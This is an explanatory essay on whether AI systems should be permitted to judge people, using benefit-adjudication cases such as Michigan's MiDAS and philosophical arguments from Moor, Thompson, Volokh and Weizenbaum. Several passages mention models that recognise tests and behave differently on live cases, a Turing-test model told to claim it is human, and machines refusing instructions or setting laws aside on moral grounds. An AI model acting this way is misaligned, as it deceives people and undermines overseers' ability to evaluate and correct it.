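# Whether AI Should Be Allowed to Judge People and Make Decisions Over Them

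## What it means to let a machine judge people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who receives a benefit, who gets bail and who gets a job. Whether they should be permitted to do this is a separate question from whether they are intelligent enough, much as the best lawyer in a country might decide a case better than the judge and still have no right to decide it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether to grant this permission. Governments have meanwhile begun to grant it, often in places that attract little attention, such as benefit offices.

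Suppose a warehouse worker resigns and claims unemployment benefit. She writes that the night shift was understaffed and unsafe. Her former employer replies that she simply walked out. In the United States, an official called an adjudicator asks whether she earned enough in the relevant period and whether she left through no fault of her own (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Where the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator asks one or both sides more questions, which can take weeks, and then decides. Either side can appeal. A machine can have four levels of involvement in this process.

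A machine can advise the adjudicator, the official who decides the case. Magesh and colleagues built such a system with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. One language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) picks out topics in the case file that need follow-up, and a second drafts questions on the topics the adjudicator selects. The adjudicator edits the questions and makes the decision. In a randomised trial on past cases, adjudicators rated the system highly, and it did much better than the historical files, but adjudicators who used it worked no better or faster than those in the same trial who worked without it.

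A machine can draft the decision. Nevada has brought in a Google-run tool to do this for unemployment appeals. A human referee still holds the hearing. The tool then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and writes a ruling, which has no force until the referee signs it. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials expected the tool to produce a draft in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, though the human check would add ten to thirty minutes. The contract required that state staff find the tool's rulings correct nine times out of ten. At that standard, one draft in ten may be wrong, and the referee has to catch the errors.

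A machine can make the decision itself, with a person available to review it afterwards. New Zealand legislated for this in 2026, though for simpler matters than a disputed resignation. Under the Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), an automated system has reviewed two benefits since 1 July, the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit. The system continues the payment if the recipient confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the recipient does not reply by the deadline. Work and Income, the country's benefit service, promises in *Modernising our processes* to tell people when it has automated a decision about them, and to have a person carry out any review they ask for.

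A machine can also make a decision and enforce it. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people it had already paid. Former claimants sued, alleging that the system found them guilty and triggered penalties without proper notice or a hearing. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounted the case of the lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September, after finally reviewing what he had sent in, it concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it returned the money. A judge at an earlier stage of the case, in the Michigan Court of Appeals (2019), wrote that the agency had "essentially ceded fraud determinations to that system". Magesh and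 colleagues put the number of false accusations at more than 20,000.

New Zealand's arrangement is closer to Michigan's than it sounds, because a person whose payment is suspended also loses money before anyone has looked at the case. New Zealand warns people, normally at least 20 working days before their information is due, and tells them that a machine made the decision. But Bauserman had a safeguard too, the right to protest, and it did not stop the seizure.

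### Judging, deciding and delegating

To judge a person, as the term is used here, is to reach a conclusion about them, such as that the warehouse worker left without good reason or that Bauserman lied. To decide is to settle what happens as a result. The worker's employer has already judged her, and her neighbours may have too, but only the adjudicator can refuse her the benefit, because the adjudicator holds *decision authority*. This is the recognised power to make a decision that binds someone, which is different from the ability to make it well. *Delegation* means giving decision authority to another person, body or machine, whether or not it can be taken back. A *machine decision* is one that takes effect without a human having made it, even if humans designed the system.

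By these definitions, Colorado and Nevada have handed over work but kept the authority, at least on paper. New Zealand has delegated authority, and so did Michigan, if the plaintiffs were right. Engineers who build systems of cooperating AI programs make a similar distinction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into parts, and recommends tighter limits on tasks whose effects can't be undone. Benefit decisions are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Michigan returned Bauserman's refund, but he had gone without it for more than three months.

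Australian law attributes some decisions made by computer programs to a human official, even though no human made them. Section 6A of its social security statute, reproduced in HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), lets the Secretary, the head of the department, arrange for programs to make decisions, and provides that a program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* contains the same rule and also lets the responsible official substitute a new decision when satisfied that the program's was incorrect.

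### Ability and power

These definitions rest on a distinction that the American philosopher James Moor (1979) drew in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, in answer to the objection that computers do not make decisions at all. In the narrow sense, he wrote, making a decision is only arriving at one, as when someone picks a card during a trick, and even a tossed coin can do that. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them and choosing on that basis. Moor thought computers could already do this too. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights with experience until it beat a champion. He did not think the program's lack of consciousness mattered, since people make many decisions without being aware of making them, for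 instance while driving in heavy traffic.

Applied to benefits, Moor's two senses of deciding show that the person with formal authority may do only a small part of the deciding. The Colorado adjudicator chooses the lines of inquiry, reads the answers and weighs them, and so decides in the broad sense, with some help. The Nevada referee hears the witnesses, but the tool sifts the evidence and applies the law. A referee who signs without going back to the file decides in little more than the narrow sense. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes systems that function as decision-makers because they structure other people's choices, even while humans formally have the final say. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise warn that formal authority does not fully describe practical influence. Identifying who has the authority to decide does not settle the factual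 question of who actually decides.

Moor used another distinction to answer people who accept all this but still insist that only humans decide, because humans use the computers. He argued that this view confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. The public uses the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision-maker. If people give a computer the same kind of power and use it in the same way, the computer is a decision-maker too. Moor thought it important to call this decision making because other descriptions play down what is at stake: "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

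New Zealand's benefit software was as able to apply the review rules on 30 June as it was on 1 July, when it gained the power to suspend an Orphan's Benefit. It gained that power because Parliament had passed an Act and the chief executive of the Ministry of Social Development had signed a notice. The Act allows much more than the ministry now uses it for. According to its statement on the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the ministry may approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under the provisions that the law specifies. The ministry intends to automate only decisions that apply fixed criteria, but the Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about such a broad power.

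A system can also have power over people without the ability to judge them well. MiDAS had the power to label people as frauds but was bad at identifying who had committed fraud. *ARC* (2026), a paper on robots, states the general rule that capability is a property of the system, whereas permission depends on where and on whom someone uses it. Being able to run unattended in a warehouse therefore does not give a machine permission to do so in a care home.

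### Predicting and judging

Much of the software that agencies apply to people makes predictions about them rather than judging them as an adjudicator would. Since about 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model trained on past fraudulent claims to give risk scores to new claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. Staff then review the claims that score above a threshold, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

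A risk score of 1% means that about one in every hundred people with that score will experience the event, as *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) explains. *Calibration* is the match between predicted and actual rates. The score describes a group, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) shows why. A statistical method uses only the recorded features of a case, so it must give the same prediction *p* to every case with the same features. The best *p* minimizes the total error over that group. If the outcome *y* is 1 for a fraudulent claim and 0 for an honest one, and error is measured as (*p* − *y*)², the best *p* is the group's average outcome. If 30 out of 100 claims with identical features are fraudulent, all 100 get a score of 0.3, including the 70 honest ones.

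*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) stresses that a prediction has an effect only through a policy or rule that acts on it. It also raises the possibility that an unfair prediction is already a wrong, since some philosophers hold that people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them. An agency could respond to a score of 0.3 by having someone glance at the file or by stopping the payment. To choose, the agency has to decide how bad it is to hold up an honest claimant compared with paying a dishonest one, and measuring the model's accuracy can't settle that.

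Judging what a person deserves or is owed is different again. The warehouse worker's claim depends on why she left and whether the law accepts that reason, not on what she will do next. If the law accepts it, the state owes her the money, even if most people whose files look like hers left on a whim. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) distinguishes *Y*, the decision somebody actually made, from *Y\**, the decision the person deserved. A model trained on *Y* learns to reproduce what past officials did, including their mistakes, and in general no single rule can predict both *Y* and *Y\** well.

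Theories of criminal punishment disagree about whether a sentence may rest partly on the risk that the offender will break the law again. Those who think punishment exists mainly to protect the public can accept this. Retributivists, who think punishment must be based on what the offender did, consider it wrong in principle, however accurate the forecast. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) sets out their case that a person should have to break the law, and not merely be "at risk" of breaking it, before losing the right to determine their own future.

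The line is less clear than these cases suggest. The British fraud score is a prediction only in the statistical sense, because it estimates whether a claim someone has already made is honest. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a predictive policing algorithm with one that processes video evidence of past crimes, and rejects the idea that the first is objectionable because it concerns the future. It argues that one can rely on predictions about people's behaviour and still respect them as agents.

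How anyone could check the machine's ability still depends on the kind of decision. Moor separated decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to back, from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as what grade to give an essay. One can check bets by counting the winners, and the bettor's reasons hardly matter. There may be no agreed right answers for essay grades, so one has to look at the justifications. Predictions can mostly be checked against results, as bets are, while verdicts about what people deserve mostly have to be checked by their justifications. Nevada's 90%, for example, measures how often state staff agree with the tool, because there are no other answers to compare it with.

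### The systems and the four views

The systems work in different ways. New Zealand's follows fixed rules. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) calls it AI, while the ministry stresses that it involves no generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. Britain's fraud model produces a statistical risk score. Colorado and Nevada use language models, which can write a whole ruling in prose. They can also get the law wrong, as Nevada's tool sometimes did in testing, though the agency says it fixed the fault. The question of permission covers all these systems, because a claimant whose payment stops is equally short of money whichever kind of program stopped it. Language models extend the question to cases that officials used to have to decide, such as those with two conflicting accounts of a resignation. A fixed rule cannot weigh such accounts, but a language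 model can at least write a ruling that does.

Most positions on what to permit are versions of four views. The first is that some judgements should be left to humans, however well a machine might make them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Moor quotes, accepted that computers could make judicial decisions but denied that anyone ought to give them the task. The second, which Moor held, is the *instrumental view* that people should choose a decision-maker by the results it produces. The third is that a decision-maker needs *legitimacy*, meaning the right to decide whether or not its decisions are good, and that only the people bound by those decisions can give it this right. The fourth is that AI may decide as long as the people responsible for it can correct it, limit it and shut it down, a property called *corrigibility*. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit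 concerned with the risks of AI, adds that people should also have chosen which decisions the machines make.

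## Why passing an intelligence test does not settle the question

Societies choose who may judge by training candidates, examining them, and appointing some of those who pass. They could treat machines similarly, giving decision authority to the systems that pass an examination. The two best-known tests that might serve are the Turing test and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. AI models have now passed the first, and the newest have scored full or nearly full marks on the second.

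### What the tests measure

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the results of running the game with five-minute conversations. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

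*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) reports a test without the five-minute limit, in which only one participant mistook the model for a person, and calls claims that a model had passed premature. A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, has since passed without a time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen ran the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because it had probably learned from far less Finnish than English. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges who questioned a person and the model side by side, 17 correctly identified which was the person, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

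The researchers instructed the model, in a prompt ChatGPT had drafted at their request, to come across as an ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one. It succeeded partly because the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They cited it in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the result depends on what the judges know about AI as well as on the model. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. These results do not show whether either model would read a benefits claimant's file correctly.

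ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what an agency would want to know. It gives a model small turn-based games without the rules or the goal, so the model has to explore, guess the goal, and plan. People can solve all the games. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, the company's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that, in the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 97%, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

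The difference between the two setups matters when deciding whether to allow an AI to judge people, because the score measures the model together with the software around it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra drops to 70.3% on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. If an agency approved a model because of its score and then ran it with different settings, it would be using a system that nobody had examined.

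ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, was impressed by the result, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is.

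### Thompson's argument

Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, doubted that any examination could be good enough. He observed that people who make unsupervised professional decisions with serious effects on others usually have to complete training and evaluation that society or the law has approved. In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985), he called this empowerment and asked what the equivalent would be for machines that diagnose patients, administer justice or launch missiles. He assumed that machines could in principle do anything people can, but worried that nobody would be able to establish that a particular machine was fit for the job.

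The obvious test of a machine is to let it do the job and watch. This isn't possible for a system that launches nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, because nobody can stage the real situation and a failure would be intolerable. Thompson thought the same problem affected any system that must respond quickly to rare events, and that it was worse the more harm a mistake would do.

This part of the argument has little force against most machines that judge people. Unemployment claims arrive in large numbers, and an agency could run a machine alongside its adjudicators for a year without acting on the machine's answers. Thompson also accepted some risk of failure. In a footnote he accepted automatic control of the power grid because failures were fairly unlikely and would probably kill few people. He described the tolerable level of risk as a moral and political decision, which an agency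 could not settle by running a trial.

Engineers use simulations where a field test is impossible. Thompson objected that a simulated test describes the world in the same terms as the specification the engineers built the system to meet, so if the specification leaves out something relevant, the test will too. People can leave a thermostat unsupervised because temperature is almost always the only thing relevant to its job. By contrast, in 1960 an American early-warning system that was working to specification raised an alert because its radar had picked up echoes off the rising moon.

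The same thing can happen on a small scale in a benefits office. Imagine a program that decides resignation cases from the length of notice, the hours and the pay. Its designers test it on a thousand old files reduced to those same three entries. The program could get every file right and still have no way to consider the warehouse worker's statement that the night shift was unsafe.

Thompson concluded that complex tasks with a serious effect on people need something close to human general intelligence, because only a system with that can notice when a normally irrelevant fact matters in a particular case. General-purpose models have weakened this objection considerably. A language model can read the worker's statement and raise the issue of unsafe working conditions even if no one created a field for it. Thompson's objection still holds for narrow systems, including many that governments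 use now, but it does not apply unchanged to language models.

His point about testing does carry over, because it concerns the people who write the tests. They have to choose the sample files and decide which answers count as correct. If they all overlook a consideration, a model won't lose marks for overlooking it too, and may be marked wrong for noticing it.

Thompson argued that complex decisions require general intelligence, but he saw no reliable way to establish that a machine has it. He thought the Turing test might do for academic purposes, but asked, "would you bet your life on it?" He argued that, almost by definition, no test can reliably detect the ability to cope with the unexpected.

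ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses his point, since it scores how well a player copes with an unfamiliar situation. But the situation is unfamiliar only to the player. The designers know the rules of every game and know that each has a solution, whereas nobody who designed the radar system had allowed for the moon. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can work out rules somebody already knows, but weaker evidence about how it would handle cases no examiner has foreseen.

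Thompson noticed that human candidates don't face such a test either. The bodies that license doctors, pilots and judges assume that candidates have the ordinary human sensitivity to whatever turns out to matter.

Thompson took a fully autonomous criminal judge as his extreme case, and argued that people would demand that it recognise the responsibility of its role, besides having general intelligence and legal competence. He thought we count on good judges to temper justice with mercy, which they do partly because of what they share with the people they judge. Appointing bodies assume this humanity in human candidates even more readily than they assume general intelligence. Thompson concluded that the only test anyone could sensibly trust is the one people undergo themselves, in which the machine would have to pass as human in ordinary life.

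### Whether a machine should have to pass as human

Even if a judge needs humanity and no examination can detect it, it does not follow that passing as human would serve as an examination for judges. It follows only that no such examination exists. People credit a human candidate with moral sensibility largely because they interpret the candidate's behaviour knowing that the candidate was born and brought up much as they were. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so a model can produce the words of a conscientious judge whether or not it has anything like a conscience. Because the model does not share people's background, the same behaviour is weaker evidence of moral sensibility.

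The test would also reward deception. To pass as a person while living among people for years, a machine would have to lie constantly about what it was. The Finnish experiment required this even for an hour's conversation, and the model had instructions to say it was human if anyone asked. A machine that admitted to being a machine would fail Thompson's test, although it might make a more trustworthy judge.

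Still, unlike an examination, ordinary life goes on for years, and nobody announces when the assessment begins. Both differences matter more now that models can sometimes recognise a test. A test score predicts how a system will behave at work only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. If a model can tell a test file from a live claim, it may handle the two differently, and the difference will not appear in the score, even if testers add more files of the same sort.

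Human candidates also know when they are being examined, but other people have seen how they behave over many years. The nearest equivalent for a machine would be for reviewers to check a random sample of its real decisions, chosen afterwards so that the machine can't tell in advance which ones will be checked. This is a way to supervise a machine that already has some authority, but it can't be used to decide whether to grant that authority in the first place, because the machine hasn't yet made any real decisions to sample.

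### Volokh's persuasion test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) thinks looking for humanity in a machine is a mistake and proposes to judge it by its output alone. His test is a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Say ten average human performers and one program each carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of experts, perhaps ten retired judges, then grades the results without knowing who or what produced them. Because the people it would replace are imperfect, the program only has to do at least as well as the average human to pass.

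The panel grades legal opinions by how well they persuade the reader that their result is right. Volokh uses persuasiveness instead of correctness because experts disagree about which opinion is correct and often think that several answers are defensible. A program built to meet this standard would write the best opinion it could for every possible outcome and pick the most persuasive. In the warehouse worker's case, it would draft one ruling that grants the benefit and another that refuses it, and issue the more convincing one.

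Volokh compares the next step to promoting a junior lawyer. A law firm reviews the lawyer's drafts one by one until it trusts their judgement, then makes them a partner and stops checking. Courts could begin with a program that drafts opinions for judges, much as Nevada's tool now does for its referees, and let it decide cases once the judges almost never need to change anything. To the objection that a machine can't be merciful, he replies that people want merciful judgments rather than merciful judges. A panel that cares about compassion can grade for it, and if the machine wins on that too, he sees no reason to care that it feels nothing.

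This answers Thompson on one important point. Someone who wants merciful sentences can check whether a judge's sentences are merciful without first settling whether the judge has a soul. Thompson did think that AI researchers should take the spiritual side of human nature more seriously. A blind comparison also removes a prejudice built into Thompson's test, since evaluators can't favor the machine for seeming human or penalize it for being a machine.

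However, persuasion is a weaker standard than it looks. Volokh argues that a panel member who is persuaded by an opinion has concluded that its result is correct, and that nobody can ask for more. But a ruling against the warehouse worker might be persuasive because it leaves out her two complaints about staffing. A reader who has only the ruling can't notice the omission, and one who reads the whole file is redoing the judge's work. Volokh partly allows for this by testing fact-finding separately, on recorded testimony where the organisers already know the truth. He also expects retired judges to resist manipulation well, since they have had decades of practice with human lawyers. The Finnish judges were not legal experts, but their mistake is still a warning. The sign they trusted most was easy for the model to imitate, and fluent legal prose may be too.

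A test can also be too small to reveal serious mistakes. If a program makes a serious mistake in a proportion *q* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test cases will include none of its mistakes is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With ten cases, a program that makes a serious mistake one time in five has about an 11% chance of making none. A thousand cases would almost certainly expose that program, but would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones, the assumption Thompson attacked.

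Human judges have rare faults too, as Volokh would point out, but these vary from judge to judge, and an appeal usually goes to a different judge. Volokh notes, when discussing hackers, that a single program might handle every case in a jurisdiction. Its faults would then recur wherever the same circumstances did, and another copy hearing the appeal would probably repeat them.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because the prediction would rest on correlations between things like syntax patterns in legal texts. Kieffaber (2026) takes the opposite side in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. He imagines a republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model applies them, and says that textualists,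 who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome it. On that view, a judge needs little of what Thompson asked for. A blind test can't settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about what a judge is for, and the organisers must decide that before they can tell the panel what to grade.

Volokh accepts that even a perfect test result would not give a machine the authority to judge. He reads the US Constitution as assuming that judges are human, and thinks AI judges would generally require a constitutional change with broad support. He also concedes that if the public does not accept a kind of judging as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if the public is being irrational. People who hold that expertise never confers a right to rule would go further, but his concession is enough to make passing the test and being appointed separate questions.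 For disputes as divisive as abortion or gun rights, Volokh would let an all-human council review the machine's decisions, and he suggests that its members might be chosen for their moral qualities and wisdom rather than their legal skill.

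## The view that some judgements belong only to humans

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, including judging, however intelligent computers become. He would have rejected even a correct judgment from a machine, whereas Volokh would accept a merciful one from a machine that feels nothing. Philosophers, a retired Supreme Court judge and two popes have since reached conclusions similar to Weizenbaum's, mostly for different reasons.

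### Weizenbaum's argument

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning what people typed into questions. People confided in it even though he explained openly how it worked. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* recounts that some of his colleagues asked for privacy while they talked to it, and that psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients. Weizenbaum began to ask which human functions people may properly hand to a machine. It seemed appropriate to him for a machine to keep an aeroplane on course, but not to interview psychiatric patients.

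In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeats that he sees "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle reach. His argument against computer judges concerns how a judge comes to know things. People learn what matters to other people by having a human body and growing up among people who treat them as human. A computer can also learn from experience, but its experience is necessarily different, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns, including those that judges and psychiatrists deal with. He concludes that a computer should not judge people, even when it would get the answer right.

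An adjudicator who has been tired and frightened at work knows from experience what the warehouse worker means when she calls the night shift unsafe. Weizenbaum thought that putting such bodily knowledge into symbols always loses something that matters for some human purposes, so a machine might lack it even with access to everything people have written about fear and tiredness. The Turing test among rock climbers gives this view a little support, since fear was the subject the model could not talk about convincingly.

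The machine might still reach the right decision about her claim. In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum allowed for this but said that it would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He compared computers that make judicial decisions to very sophisticated coin-flippers. Suppose a coin happened to come up heads for every innocent defendant and tails for every guilty one. Every verdict would be correct, but a defendant could still complain that nobody had tried the case. In a 1972 remark that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, Weizenbaum also worried that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", people have no basis for challenging it.

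The argument is weakest where it infers that machines are unfit to judge because their experience differs from that of humans. *Human-like Computers* observes that Weizenbaum thought the difference between human and machine socialisation so obvious that he did not bother to state it. His remarks about bodies and upbringing partly fill this gap. They make it plausible that a machine lacks some human knowledge, but they don't establish that a judge needs that knowledge, or needs it in every kind of case. Checking whether someone earned enough to qualify for a benefit, for example, doesn't seem to require knowledge that comes from having a body.

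### The replies of McCarthy and Moor

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disliked the book. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) wrote that taking Weizenbaum literally would rule out medicine and experimental biology, since both analyse living things as interacting parts, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally. Weizenbaum answered in April 1976, and McCarthy replied. Much of the exchange is about politics and the Defense Department, but two disagreements bear on whether machines may judge people.

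One was about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would greatly damage human culture. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people at all, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities.

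If the damage counts as part of the result, a careful enough study of results will find it. McCarthy proposed such a study when he asked whether machine therapy would be immoral given medicine's usual tests for efficacy and side effects. Those tests could detect a patient's lowered self-image but would probably miss a slow change in how a whole culture thinks about people. Such a change would still be a consequence, so someone who chooses decision-makers by their results could take the prediction seriously and ask for evidence. To that extent, Weizenbaum's case against machine therapy does not rest on principle alone.

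The other disagreement was about alienness. McCarthy gave the counterexample of people who are both deaf and blind, whose experience is very different from everyone else's but who develop surprisingly similar views of the world. The example shows that a mind can reach an ordinary understanding of human life with much less sensory information than most people get. However, deaf-blind people have human bodies, and those who learn to communicate do so because other people put effort into helping them. Weizenbaum thought a computer must lack both. Language models are a better test of his claim because they have neither, yet discuss human concerns very fluently. Whether they understand those concerns or only reproduce the way people write about them is still disputed.

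McCarthy also asked, reasonably, for a definition. Weizenbaum had called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and McCarthy wanted to know how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. Weizenbaum, as Front Porch Republic quotes him, ruled out computers for any human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". That clearly includes psychotherapy and probably includes criminal sentencing, but it is hard to say whether it includes deciding an unemployment claim. Weizenbaum had already written, "No wonder we talk past one another," when McCarthy challenged him to a public debate, with a list of questions that included whether a computer could ever understand humans.

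Moor replied more calmly three years later. He took Weizenbaum to mean that computers are outsiders to human affairs, as people can be outsiders to another culture, and answered that Weizenbaum was confusing lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat the members of a remote tribe better than any of them could, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat a bacterial infection even though it will never have one.

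Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by the "bases" of a decision. If Weizenbaum meant the machine's internal workings, Moor thought we could learn little by comparing them with a human's, because how similar they seem depends on how we describe them. Samuel's checkers program, for example, looks ahead as a human player does, but it also uses a formula, which a human player does not. If Weizenbaum meant the justifications a machine could offer, Moor argued that these need not be bad. A computer might conceivably support its verdicts with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice. Moor presented this as a remote possibility, but current language models can cite precedents and argue from them, with varying reliability.

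This is a good answer to the claim that a machine could not judge competently, but a weaker answer to the claim that a machine should not judge. Moor partly admitted this when he allowed that there may be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to make some decisions. Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy also suggests another meaning of "bases". He worried that patients would come to see themselves as objects, and whether they did might depend on what was treating them, however good its reasons. He did not develop this into an argument about judges, but later philosophers have.

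### Respect and the moral weight of a decision

The philosopher Christine Susienka does so in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). The paper is about people who already have duties to the person whose case they decide, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. The central argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A judge owes a defendant *recognition respect*, which is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents.
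2. To show this respect in a high-stakes case, someone must make the decision their own, with an awareness of what it will do to this particular person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Therefore, leaving such a decision to an AI system denies the defendant the respect they are owed, even if the decision is the one that human experts would have made.

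The argument above would hold even if machines never made mistakes, though Susienka also shares the more familiar concern that nobody answers for the mistakes they do make. When a court sends a person to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a person's life-saving treatment, a human who appreciates what is at stake for that person should make the decision and communicate it. Reading out the machine's answer is not enough. By this standard, a Nevada referee who signs the tool's draft without making its reasoning their own has not given the claimant what they are owed, even though the signature makes the ruling valid.

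The third step has support from other philosophers. Susienka quotes Robert Sparrow's view that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, writing about weapons, list abilities that moral judgement might require, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations. They maintain that machines cannot have any of these abilities, even in principle. The argument doesn't depend on this strong claim about all future machines, only on the systems now available lacking whatever the second step requires.

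The second step is easier to doubt. Suppose two defendants receive the same sentence for the same offence, for reasons given in the same words. The first defendant's judge lay awake over the decision, and the second's did not care about it. If the second defendant has a complaint, then respect depends on something in the judge as well as on the treatment. Many people would think the complaint is fair, and would also object to a surgeon who felt nothing when a patient died. Susienka says that we ought to feel something when we make a life-changing decision about another person. But the defendant may never find out what the judge felt, and it would be odd to value the judge's concern above a year off the sentence.

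Susienka adds that people deserve a judgement about their own case, whereas an AI system describes people who resemble them in a few respects. This objection applies well to risk scores, which describe groups, but less well to a language model that has been given the warehouse worker's statement and responds to what she wrote about the night shift. The model does rely on patterns from other people's writing, but an experienced adjudicator also relies on experience with earlier claimants, and few people would call that a failure to consider the case in hand.

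### Mercy, wrongdoing and the law's exceptions

Another argument is that mercy means giving up some of a penalty one has the right to impose, out of concern for the person who would suffer it. A machine can impose a lighter sentence, but if it has no concern for anyone, this is not mercy. Similarly, a falling branch can injure someone but cannot wrong them, because it is not a moral agent. If MiDAS was not a moral agent either, it did not wrong Grant Bauserman when it labelled him a fraud. Only the people who built it, bought it or left it running could have wronged him. Moor likewise held that computers which are not persons cause their decisions but are not morally responsible for them, so the humans who use them always are.

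This doesn't clearly count against machine judges. Volokh would point out that a prisoner released five years early is unlikely to mind whether a person or a machine granted the leniency. Bauserman also still had people to blame for the wrongdoing.

The argument is stronger when it concerns the law itself and not only the defendant. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who claims that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Some people refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act, and juries have sometimes acquitted defendants who were plainly guilty under the law. A system that predicts how judges would apply existing law does not assess whether that law should be applied. Developers could build one that does, and some language models already refuse instructions on moral grounds. But a system that set laws aside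 would hardly reassure people who are uneasy about a machine applying them.

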